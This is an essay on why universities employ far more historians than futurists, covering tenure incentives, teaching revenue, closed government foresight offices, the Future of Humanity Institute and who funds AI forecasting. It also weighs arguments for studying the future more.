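A historian can apply to any history department with a vacancy in the right period, but a forecaster has fewer options. Hines calls foresight in American universities "precarious" and says only the programmes at Houston and Hawaii have lasted. More often, academics interested in the future add a course or two on it to another degree. A forecaster will therefore probably apply to departments of economics, geography or engineering, and compete in each with people who spent their whole doctorate on that subject.

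Pay is weak evidence of how employers see such candidates. *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2020) found that people with interdisciplinary dissertations earned less in their first year after the PhD. But this varied by field, and in lower-paying fields those who combined distant topics tended to earn more.

If the forecaster gets a job, the tenure committee may meet too early to judge the work's value. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers from 2001 for fourteen years. They called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for citing combinations of journals that nobody had cited together before. Over the fourteen years, such a paper had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in its field than a comparable paper with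 no new combinations. In the first three years, though, its odds were lower. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to pull ahead. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

If the forecaster publishes a highly novel paper in 2030, the committee that meets in 2033 will see a paper in a modest journal with few citations after three years. Outside experts could still say in their letters that the paper is brilliant. But the forecaster might sensibly spend those six years on something safer and leave the question about 2056 until after tenure. The history of electric motors would be a good choice, so both researchers might end up studying the past.

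None of these studies was specifically about research on the future. They measured unusual combinations of keywords, fields or journals, which a forecast that just extends a price trend may not contain. The effects are also too small to explain much of the imbalance. In the Australian scheme, the most mixed proposals succeeded about 72% as often as those in a single field. Someone who faced the same disadvantage four times, when seeking publication, a grant, a job and tenure, would get through about a quarter as often. It would take more than ten such stages to produce a ratio of 30 to 1. The disadvantage may have a larger effect on people who expect it and never start, but they are mostly missing from these studies.

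### Climate science as a test

Climate scientists forecast the temperature in 2100 and still get tenure. Karnofsky mentions their field in a footnote as an exception, an academic subject that invests a lot in forecasting. A climate modeller builds a model from the physics of heat, air and water and checks whether it reproduces the temperatures of the past century. The modeller then works out how warm 2100 would be if emissions followed a given path, and other groups can run the same path through their own models. Colleagues therefore have plenty to assess long before 2100, which suggests that researchers can make a career of studying the distant future.

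Each explanation of the imbalance implies something different about where the study of the future should do well:

| Explanation | Where the study of the future should do well | Does climate science fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't judge the work | Where the public has some other reason to trust the researchers | Yes, if trust in physics and weather forecasts carries over |
| There is no standard method | Where a trained person can reuse the same procedure, whatever the public thinks | Yes |
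| The subject needs many disciplines and is distressing | Where one discipline is enough and the subject isn't upsetting | No |
| Forecasting is the wrong shape for a field | Where forecasts come out of research into how something works | Yes |

Two of Bostrom's obstacles, the need to combine many disciplines and a gloomy subject, may slow a field down, but climate science shows that they can't be enough to keep it tiny. Climate science draws on physics, chemistry, biology and economics, and its forecasts are often grim, yet it has thousands of researchers.

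The other three explanations all fit climate science, because it has public trust, a standard method and plenty of questions about how the climate works. To tell them apart, we need cases with some of these advantages but not others. Demographers have a standard method, and it supports an established profession even though few people quote population tables to impress others. Toffler had an admiring public but no standard method, and the academic boom of those years didn't last. Both cases support the explanation based on a missing method over Hanson's theory.

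Election models are evidence for Karnofsky's view. Forecasters have a fairly standard method of averaging the polls and correcting for past errors, and the public follows their forecasts avidly and can check them in November. Yet election modelling is not a large part of political science, which suggests that neither a method nor public interest is enough to attract scholars. Some political scientists publish election forecasts, but the best-known models have come from news sites.

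On this evidence, the study of the future does best in universities when it has a method that others can reuse and belongs to a discipline that also explains something. A forecaster would probably do better as an economist who studies why companies move and also publishes a projection for 2056 than as a professor of foresight. But three or four cases are too few to be sure, and governments also spend heavily on climate research, so money may explain some of the success that seems to come from a good method.

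## Who pays for the study of the past and of the future

American colleges pay historians mainly to teach. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences counted 1,087,940 undergraduate enrolments in history departments' courses in the fall of 2023, or about 61 for each faculty member. A student taking three history courses was counted three times. A college that hires someone to teach the history of technology also gets some research on the steam engine, even if nobody would have paid for the research alone.

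Most of these enrolments didn't come from history majors. The average department had 63 juniors and seniors majoring in history, which comes to about 79,000 nationally. Even if each of them took four history courses that term, they would account for less than a third of the total. Many of the other students presumably enrolled because their college required some history.

If the average historian, including part-timers, costs a college $60,000 a year (an invented and probably low figure), the 17,870 faculty cost about $1.1 billion a year. That is nearly $1,000 for each of that fall's enrolments, counting one student in one course as an enrolment. If as many students enrolled again in the spring, the cost would be roughly $500 per enrolment. Most four-year colleges probably take in more than that from fees and public money, so teaching can pay for the historians' posts.

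### When the students leave

If teaching pays for history posts, the number of posts should fall when the number of students falls. In the Midwest, the number of students earning history degrees fell 50% from 2012 to 2024, and the number of history faculty fell 28% from 2015 to 2024. In the Northeast, degrees fell 44% and faculty 21%. Degrees fell by less than 40% in every other region. The American Historical Association, which reports these figures, says only that the regional differences in jobs appear to correspond with those in majors.

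The caution is sensible, because a college that is short of students in every subject may cut history along with the rest, and a department with fewer teachers may attract fewer majors. Course enrolments also matter, and 54% of department chairs thought theirs had held steady or grown between 2020 and 2023. Yet 45% said their departments had lost tenured or tenure-track posts over the same years.

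The number of history posts falls more slowly than the number of degrees because colleges rarely dismiss tenured historians and instead cut posts by not replacing those who retire. Together, departments lost an average of 1,110 faculty a year over the two years before the Academy's survey, about two-thirds of them to retirement, and hired 660 for 2023–24. The Association advertised 213 tenured or tenure-track jobs in 2024–25, a fifth fewer than the year before. About 990 people started history doctorates in fall 2023.

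Nationally, history has lost more than 3,000 teaching posts since 2015, about five times the membership of the Association of Professional Futurists. So the imbalance is shrinking, but mainly because there are fewer historians.

### A subject that few students take

Futures studies gets hardly any income from teaching. Schools need history teachers, and those teachers need somebody to teach them. Very few schools teach the future as a subject, though the non-profit Teach the Future is trying to persuade them to. Ross Dawson used to list two undergraduate degrees in the field, one in Hungary and one in the United States, but both have closed. The closest remaining option is at Kyushu University in Japan, where undergraduates can study futures as part of a design course. A university would need about 600 course enrolments a term to employ ten futurists on the same terms as historians, which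 is a lot to expect from a small master's programme.

Even well-known programmes have shrunk or closed. Corvinus University in Budapest now offers only one elective in futures studies. Tamkang University in Taiwan merged its futures institute, one of the most significant in Asia, into a college of education in 2024. At Swinburne University in Australia, where Richard Slaughter founded the Australian Foresight Institute in 1999, the last foresight students finished around 2016. According to Dawson's site, each remaining programme survives because a particular person keeps it going. When a historian retires, the department may lose a post, but the university seldom stops teaching history.

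Hines blames the precarious state of American programmes partly on a university climate that doesn't favour anything new, small and innovative. He mentioned a master's in design futures due to start at Arizona State University as one hopeful sign, but it isn't on Dawson's list.

A small field could pool its students across several universities. Futurists have tried this for thirty years, according to Dubai Future Foundation's *Building a ‘Star Alliance’ in Futures Studies*, an account of a meeting in November 2025. Southern Cross University funded an online course in 1994 that started well and then collapsed in an internal quarrel. In 2001, a group of 25 people from different countries got money to design a global master's degree and agreed on a plan. After the group went home, their universities pulled out because they were worried about control and intellectual property.

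Since 2018 the field's international federation has also accredited university programmes, as it describes in *The World Futures Studies Federation (2017–2025)*. Accreditation may reassure deans who doubt the subject is serious, but they still have to find students.

### The public-good argument

Without students, somebody has to want the research itself. Economists have a standard explanation of why too few people would pay for it:

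1. Once somebody publishes a forecast, everyone can use it, whether or not they helped to pay.
2. So whoever pays for the forecast gets only a small part of its value.
3. People rarely pay more for something than it is worth to them.
4. So society gets fewer forecasts than it would be worth paying for.

Suppose a forecast of how cheap batteries will change where factories go would cost 10 to produce and be worth 2 to each of fifty towns. Its total value is 100, so producing it would leave society 90 better off. But a town that paid for it alone would lose 8, and each town would rather wait for another to pay. The forecast is a public good, meaning nobody can keep others from benefiting and one town's use leaves no less for the rest.

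The first step fails if the buyer keeps the forecast secret, as companies usually do. The third step leaves out governments, which could tax each town 0.2 to pay for the forecast, and philanthropists, who may not want anything in return.

A larger difficulty is that the public-good argument applies equally to history. Anyone can use a published discovery about the year 1215, and whoever paid for the research gets little of the benefit, so we should expect too little research on both the past and the future. But historians can also sell teaching, because a college can turn away students who don't pay. The public-good argument therefore helps explain the imbalance only in combination with the difference in teaching between the two fields.

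Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk mostly benefits people who don't exist yet. They would gladly pay the present generation for it, but they have no way to do so. Suppose a forecast that costs 300 would help prevent a catastrophe, and is worth 100 to people now alive and 900 to their descendants. A government that cared only about the living would refuse to fund it, although its total value is 1,000.

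Governments can in a sense send their descendants the bill, by borrowing money that later taxpayers repay. However, the living still have to decide to do it. And the missing payment from the future matters only when a forecast costs more than it is worth to people now alive. At a cost of 10 and a value of 100 to the living, a government should buy the forecast without giving the unborn a thought. Most foresight is cheap in this way, so if governments don't buy it, they must have some other reason. (The dead can't pay historians either, except for the few who left endowments.)

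One reason is that prevention wins few votes. The political scientist Daniel Drezner points out that politicians can earn credit for responding to a crisis but almost none for preventing one, because voters rarely think about what would otherwise have happened. A minister who widened the roads in 1902 would have annoyed taxpayers at once, and few drivers in 1932 would have been grateful that the wider roads had prevented traffic jams.

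### Three offices in Washington

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to tell its members what new technologies might lead to, which is close to what Wells wanted. By the 1990s it cost about $20 million a year. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began by cutting Congress's own staff. Critics also complained that the office's reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The office closed in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so members could reopen it by funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, now does some of the same work.

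The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, created in 1973, compared American military strength with that of rivals, often looking 20 to 30 years ahead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the office, saying it had anticipated China's military challenge decades in advance with only about a dozen staff and some $20 million a year for research. But *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) called the office often secretive, so outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether it was worth the money.

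On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reassign everyone in its Office of Net Assessment and cancel the office's contracts, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match the department's priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Fox News (2025) quoted Senator Chuck Grassley, who was pleased to save taxpayers over $20 million a year. Republican critics said the office had taken on projects unrelated to its mission. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the closure was at least partly political, citing a Pentagon post the next day that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

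Saving money can't have been the main reason, since the Pentagon spends $20 million about every twelve minutes. Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget, according to the *Office of Net Assessment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites the Washington Post. But a list of senior posts issued by the Department of Defense (2026) in August 2026 puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Probably the office still exists but its head no longer ranks as a senior official.

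The third office, the Strategic Futures Group, wrote *Global Trends*, a report from the US intelligence agencies on the next fifteen to twenty years. The series began in 1997, and a new edition came out every four or five years. QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column hostile to Gabbard, credits past editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and more international migration. In August 2025 Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group and dropped the edition it had already drafted.

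Gabbard accused the group and another unit of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects" in a letter to staff quoted in Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Her office, ODNI, explained in a fact sheet that the group was originally meant to be a long-range forecasting arm. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports the official view that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. It also reports that former officials told the New York Times the draft's warnings about climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without reading the draft.

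Eliminating the group was also part of a much larger cut to Gabbard's office, which was shrinking from nearly 2,000 staff to about 1,300. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported further cuts there in July 2026. In September the office's website still listed the elimination of "politicized offices" among its achievements, so the group seems unlikely to return soon.

All three offices were small, and closing them saved very little money. But any description of the next twenty years also implies something about present policies, and a government that dislikes the implication can close the office that wrote it. Historians annoy politicians too, and a quarter of history chairs told the Academy they were concerned about their faculty's academic freedom. But historians work in more than a thousand departments with their own students, and no single official can close them all. American colleges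 cut their history posts by less than 2% a year after 2015, while the Office of Net Assessment lost its whole staff in a day.

### Finland and Dubai

Some governments have kept funding the study of the future. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its seventeen members are all MPs, and once in each parliamentary term they respond to the government's report on the future. The committee may have lasted because its members do some of the work themselves, which gives them a reason to defend it. Few members of the US Congress had much to lose when the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

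In Dubai, the government's Future Foundation trains officials for six months and certifies them as foresight practitioners. A government academy in the Philippines is running its foresight certificate course for the fourteenth time. According to Dawson's site, these two now issue more foresight credentials than any university. The governments are mostly paying for training. An official who has learned to run a scenario workshop may well plan better, but won't necessarily find out anything new about the world in 2056.

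Dubai's rulers don't face elections, so they can spend money on prevention without needing voters to reward them for it. Dubai fits Drezner's point, but Finland doesn't, because its MPs need votes as much as American politicians do. Voters' indifference to prevention makes government foresight fragile but not impossible.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Philanthropists can ignore voters and students alike. The best-documented case is the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It was meant to last three years and lasted nineteen. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's history and warns that it isn't unbiased. These were its main funders:

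| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 and 2018 | £14.9 million |

The Martin School's money came from James Martin, a technology writer who thought this century would determine whether civilisation succeeded or failed. The European Research Council later added €2 million. The Oxford Times also names Elon Musk as a past funder.

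In the early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and that the institute had none of these. To pay the bills, it took whatever grants it could get and did some research it thought less important. Its first big project, for the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

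After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, the institute no longer lacked money. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to more than three times what the other funders in the table had given, and the institute grew to about 40 staff. But it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of the £13.3 million granted in 2018 remained unspent. According to Sandberg, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

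The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Oxford has said little publicly about why it closed the institute, though a university spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that it had been a "difficult decision". Cherwell also recalled two scandals, one over Bostrom and the other over Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism who had been arrested for fraud. Both came well after 2020, so they can't explain the freeze, but they may have made it easier to let the contracts run out.

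Sandberg accepts that the institute was partly to blame. He says it neglected university politics, several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages, and kept its informal habits after it had grown too large for them. The faculty's position is also understandable, because a philosophy department with few administrators had to look after a large group working on AI, pandemics and other subjects, and found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines.

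The institute's first decade supports the view that few researchers study the future because few people will pay for it. Its last few years don't, because it had millions of pounds it couldn't spend. Donors paid for the research, but their money didn't give the institute a secure place in the university. Its researchers were on contracts of two or three years, whereas a historian with tenure can keep their job despite a bad relationship with the faculty office.

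### Forecasts that firms keep

Companies want to know about the future too. Hines thinks foresight in the United States is much stronger in business and government than in universities. But a company gets the most from a forecast when its rivals don't have it. A battery maker that expects a town to become a centre of the industry will want to buy land there before telling anybody. Whatever its planners learn stays in the company, so scholars can't build on it or check it later. Shell's scenarios became famous partly because outsiders rarely hear about this kind of work.

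Amlin was an exception. Nearly all insurers used the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin worried that an error in one of them could hit the whole industry at once, as shared mistakes had hit the banks in 2008. No insurer could remove that risk alone, so there was little point in keeping the findings secret. The work led to a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg calls it useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute, which passed it on to other researchers at Oxford.

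Many companies don't buy foresight at all. One reader of Hines's blog said executives don't want to hire futurists because they think they are the best futurists in the building. The reader's employer had nevertheless paid well-known futurists good money to speak to its senior managers, though such fees don't fund research.

### Who pays for work on AI's future

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, leading AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and specialised research centres now pursue its topics. They also do most of the paid work on AI's future in 2026. Nobody seems to publish complete accounts, but headcounts give a rough idea of who pays. Of about 1,370 people in AI safety, four companies employ 373, or 27%. The UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office together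 have about 125, or 9%. Most of the rest work for non-profits and universities, largely on donors' money.

Few donors fund the study of the future. Open Philanthropy has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and most of its money has come from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has funded many of the AI forecasters, including those at AI Impacts and at Epoch AI, the biggest of the five groups that forecast AI full time. It has also paid for some of the best evidence on whether such forecasts are any good. It employed Muehlhauser when he reviewed the record of long-range forecasting, and it paid for Mullins's follow-up study.

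Depending on a few donors is risky. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's company launched a fund for work on the long-term future, which quickly became one of the largest in the field. The fund collapsed with the company that November, and some people never got the money they had been promised.

A few donors are enough to support so few forecasters. If each of the 45 people in the five groups costs $250,000 a year, the total is about $11 million, or 1% of the $1.1 billion assumed above for American historians. The number of AI forecasters could double if one rich enthusiast started funding them, or halve if one existing donor lost interest.

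## Whether the imbalance is a mistake

If one rich enthusiast can double the number of people who forecast AI, it matters whether doubling it would do any good. A field may be small because few people will pay for it and still be as large as it ought to be. People who think the study of the future is too small usually rely on some version of this argument from influence:

1. People can affect the future but not the past.
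2. Knowledge is worth more where it can guide action.
3. More study of the future would produce knowledge that can guide action.
4. So more effort should go to the future than goes to it now.

Hanson has made the first point repeatedly. The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) accepts something like the conclusion, at least for social scientists. In *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, a review of Hanson's book, he complains that there are departments of history but none of the future, and that social scientists give the future "a great deal less attention" than they should.

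Whether more study of the future would produce useful knowledge depends on the question. Long-range forecasts have a better record on what will be technically possible than on most other things.

### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a town thinks there is an even chance that a battery factory will arrive within twenty years and need a lot of electricity. Making the town's new substation big enough would cost an extra $4 million now, or $10 million if the town had to rebuild it later. Waiting would cost $5 million on average, so the town does better to build now. (All these numbers are invented, and they ignore interest.)

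A forecaster then offers to predict whether the factory will come, and is right 60% of the time, whether the prediction is yes or no. If the forecaster says no, the chance of a factory drops to 40%, and waiting costs $4 million on average, the same as building now. The town does no better than if it had built without asking, so the forecast is worth nothing. If the forecaster is right 70% of the time, waiting after a "no" costs $3 million on average, which saves the town $1 million. The forecaster says no half the time, so the forecast is worth $500,000.

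Getting from 60% to 70% is therefore worth enough to one town to pay an AI forecaster for two years, at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier. Getting from 50% to 60% is worth nothing, because knowledge is only valuable if it is good enough to change what somebody does. The town also has to believe the forecaster, which took some time even at Shell.

### How much anyone can change

People can obviously affect tomorrow, but Hanson, who has done as much as anyone to publicise the imbalance, argues in *Future Influence Is Hard* that they mostly can't affect the next millennium. He argues that someone a thousand years ago who somehow knew that an industrial revolution was likely within a few millennia could have done very little about it. They might have slightly improved the prospects of their family, or perhaps their nation, mostly for the next few years or decades.

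Hanson thinks the same has been true at almost every time and place, and asks for concrete arguments that today is different. The physicist Max Tegmark had said on a podcast that this is a unique moment after 13.8 billion years, when people can make a "spectacular difference" to the future of life in much of the cosmos. Hanson suspects that people say such things to affirm their values. He notes that groups that discuss the distant future spend much more time on which outcomes they would like than on how to bring them about.

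Bostrom suggests that until the first atomic bomb in 1945, there was arguably no significant existential risk that people could do anything about. Nobody in 1026 could have ended human history. If people can now end it, or stop others from ending it, today is unusual in the way Hanson asks about.

Bostrom also argues that even a very small influence would be enough to matter. If the earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ more people could live on it. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. On these figures, using one's influence well would matter more than almost anything else, even if Hanson is right that each person's influence is tiny.

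That conclusion depends on some disputed ethics. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead's summary of his dissertation, lists four questions it depends on. Beckstead answers that it is important that people exist in the future, that extra periods of human flourishing matter no less once there have been many, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should take gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A reader who disagrees with any of these answers may well reach a different conclusion. There is also a practical difficulty, because nobody can measure a change in risk of a millionth of a percentage point. A researcher who hopes to have lowered the risk by that much can't rule out having raised it.

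The argument from influence doesn't depend on these numbers, though. Hanson accepts that people have some influence over the next few decades, a period that includes factories in 2056 and much else that counts as long-range. He also advises anyone who wants to influence the future to look for small variations on the most likely scenarios, which requires somebody to work out what those scenarios are. His objection is a good reason to study the next fifty years instead of the next thousand, but it doesn't favour studying the past over either.

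### History as a guide to the future

Some people reject the idea that useful knowledge should come first. When Bostrom compared the number of papers on human extinction with the number on dung beetles, Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called the comparison "pointless criticism of other legitimate avenues of research". But the argument is only that knowledge is worth more where it can guide action, not that it is otherwise worthless. People can value knowing how the Romans heated their baths and still think it more urgent to know whether the river will flood. A country that values knowledge of its past for its own sake has a reason to employ historians, but that reason doesn't determine how many. People are also curious about the future, as sales of science fiction suggest.

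Futurists also need historians because, as Musgrave puts it, all the evidence about how human societies behave comes from the past. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because of what the economic historian Paul David found about electricity. Electric motors did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much. A historian who studies how electric motors changed American factories may help forecast what AI or cheap batteries will do.

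The historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage think their discipline should do more of this. In *The bonfire of the humanities?*, the introduction to *The History Manifesto* (2014), they complain that people who study the future barely look at the past. The Oxford Martin School's commission on the long term, which reported in 2013, had no historians. Most of the evidence in its report's section "Looking Back to Look Forward" came from the previous thirty years.

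Guldi and Armitage criticize their fellow historians nearly as harshly. The average American history dissertation covered about 75 years in 1900 but only about 30 by 1975. They say that between about 1975 and 2005, historians mostly studied periods of five to fifty years and lost whatever influence they had on policy to economists. They see signs that longer histories are coming back. If Guldi and Armitage are right, forecasters need historians to ask different questions more than they need more historians.

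A longer view of the past can still mislead. Econlib quotes the economist Robert Fogel recalling a remark by his teacher Simon Kuznets. Economists in 1850 wrote that the progress of the last decade had been too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same about the last fifty years. Kuznets thought science-fiction writers had come closer, though Heinlein's record suggests he overrated them. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of expecting a recent trend to continue forever. EUISS mentions futurists who saw divorce rising from the 1960s and predicted the end of marriage, but marriage rates have been stable since the 1990s at about half their earlier level.

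In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) tries to show how historians could avoid both errors. He divides the causes of any event into structure, agency and contingency. The French Revolution, for example, had slow causes such as weak royal finances, but it also depended on choices such as the king's attempt to flee Paris, and on accidents such as the terrible harvest of 1788. To think about the future, Gilman would first assess the slow causes at work today, then write scenarios for how various choices and accidents might combine with them. He contrasts this method with that of the American social scientists who, in the 1950s and 1960s, assumed that the forces they thought had made the West modern would lead every other country to the same outcome.

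The method works less well when historians apply it to the future. Historians know which facts to look at because they know how things turned out, but a forecaster doesn't know whether online influencers will shape the culture of the next fifty years or be remembered like the hipsters of the early 2000s, as Gilman puts it. Gilman admits this and says the main aim is to widen people's sense of what could happen. That makes the method hard to test, because planners who considered ten futures and were surprised by an eleventh could still say the exercise had been good practice.

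Few historians seem to have taken up the work. *Only Hindsight* begins with a conference organiser asking a friend to suggest a good "Historian of the Future", at any fee, and for a few minutes the friend can't think of one. But historians may be better placed than futurists to get paid for the work. According to History News Network, the University at Albany introduced a general requirement called "Challenges for the 21st Century", for courses on the historical roots of problems that students will face. A historian who teaches such a course gets enrolments that a professor of foresight would struggle to attract.

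### Speculation and present problems

Studying the future could also do harm by drawing attention away from the present. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticises a habit in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Someone begins with an "if", such as machines that could read people's thoughts, and moves on to a "then", such as the need to protect the privacy of brain scans. The "if" is then forgotten, and a problem with a technology that may never exist seems urgent.

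Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce and shouldn't be wasted on implausible futures. While people worried about thought-reading machines, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes treat tremors and severe depression and can alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann thought this deserved ethicists' attention. He did approve of the debate on global warming, because people had first checked that the trend was real, and the forecast didn't depend on any scientific breakthrough.

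Some of Nordmann's examples of incredible futures now look more credible than others. He quoted the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer links, which reported that patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and that at this rate of improvement they might communicate at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. That didn't happen, and Nordmann was right to distrust the extrapolation. But he also criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann thought this shifted the burden of proof, and compared it to the tactics of creationists. Human-level AI by 2050 no longer looks incredible, and anyone who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have started thinking about it late.

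The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. Roache called speculation a red herring. On this view, work should be judged by how much good it does, and preparing for an unlikely event can be worthwhile if the event would be bad enough. People who buy fire insurance reason the same way, though insurers have records of past fires to work from and ethicists have nothing similar for thought-reading machines.

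Roache's reply shows that speculation can be worthwhile, but not that people speculate about the right things. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto warned that there was too little serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, warned against filling that gap with speculative ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation because it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, worry that funders who expect all research to have a practical impact will leave no room for speculative work that was never meant to have one.

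One sensible compromise, proposed in an opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School, is that conclusions should be more theoretical and less practical the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features. For example, a philosopher can ask what privacy would mean if machines could read minds, but shouldn't yet draft laws to regulate those machines.

Nordmann's worry is mostly about public attention, and it may be justified there, since one frightening story about the future can dominate the news for a week. It applies less to university posts. So few people forecast AI full time that doubling their number would barely reduce the number of people available to think about brain implants.

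### Preparing without predicting

Perhaps people can prepare for the future without knowing much about it. A town with a well-trained fire brigade doesn't need to predict which house will burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy for AI. They call it resilience, which means taking steps now to limit the damage when something unexpected happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they don't trust the alternative, which is to estimate the probability of each disaster and weigh it against the costs of prevention. An insurer can base a probability on many similar past events, such as car accidents, and a poker player can base one on an exact model of the game. For catastrophic risks from AI, they say, neither exists, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

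Many of the measures they propose would help in almost any future. Governments could set up early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI. They point out that engineers dealt with the early internet's worms and viruses by improving browsers, testing software automatically and paying people to report bugs, rather than by restricting access to computers.

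Bostrom had already objected to any policy of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, because nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. His objection only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since their measures mostly come before the harm. It applies if AI can cause a disaster so large that no emergency response would help.

Resilience doesn't remove the need to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor divide their measures into four groups and say that three will help whatever happens. The fourth, which includes encouraging competition and the open release of AI models, will help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead with it cautiously because they expect AI to be normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that even though AI's effects may well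 be gradual at first, this doesn't make it a continuation of past technologies. A minister choosing between these views needs a forecast, even one without a probability.

Even people who assume they can't predict much rely on forecasts. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the ability to handle many different outcomes, because there is "profound uncertainty" about what advanced AI will do. But its first assumption is that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Without that forecast, a government would have little reason to build this ability before any other.

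Narayanan and Kapoor also support studying the future. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, by paying for research on risks and for joint projects between people who disagree. They distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty that it mostly can't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More measurement is unlikely to do the same for an analyst's estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor put the danger that an AI system will catastrophically pursue goals its makers didn't intend in the same category as the asteroid, since research could show whether the danger is real. If so, even two prominent sceptics give a reason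 to do more of this research.

Resilience also has the same political problem as foresight. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask why governments haven't invested in resilience, and blame the number of agencies and legislators who would have to cooperate. A government may decide it can do without forecasting because it can rely on resilience, and then not fund resilience either.

### How many futurists would be enough

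Whether the imbalance is a mistake is best judged by asking if the next researcher would do more good studying the future of technology or its past. The ratio of historians to futurists isn't enough to answer this. There are also far more dentists than astronauts, and few people think that ratio should change.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 historians and 100 futurists, and that the value of each field grows with the logarithm of its size, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If H is the number of historians and F the number of futurists, then:

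value of history = a × ln H

value of futurism = b × ln F

Here a and b stand for how much history and the study of the future matter, and H and F are the numbers of historians and futurists. One more historian adds about a/H, and one more futurist adds about b/F. If these differ, moving a post to the field where it adds more does some good, so the best split makes them equal, which happens when H/F = a/b. The ratio of historians to futurists should therefore match the ratio of the two fields' importance, and 100 to 1 is right only if history matters 100 times as much.

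If the two fields matter equally, moving 100 posts from history to futurism would reduce the value of history research by about 0.01 units and increase that of futurism research by about 0.69. The move would therefore be worthwhile unless history matters more than about 69 times as much as futurism.

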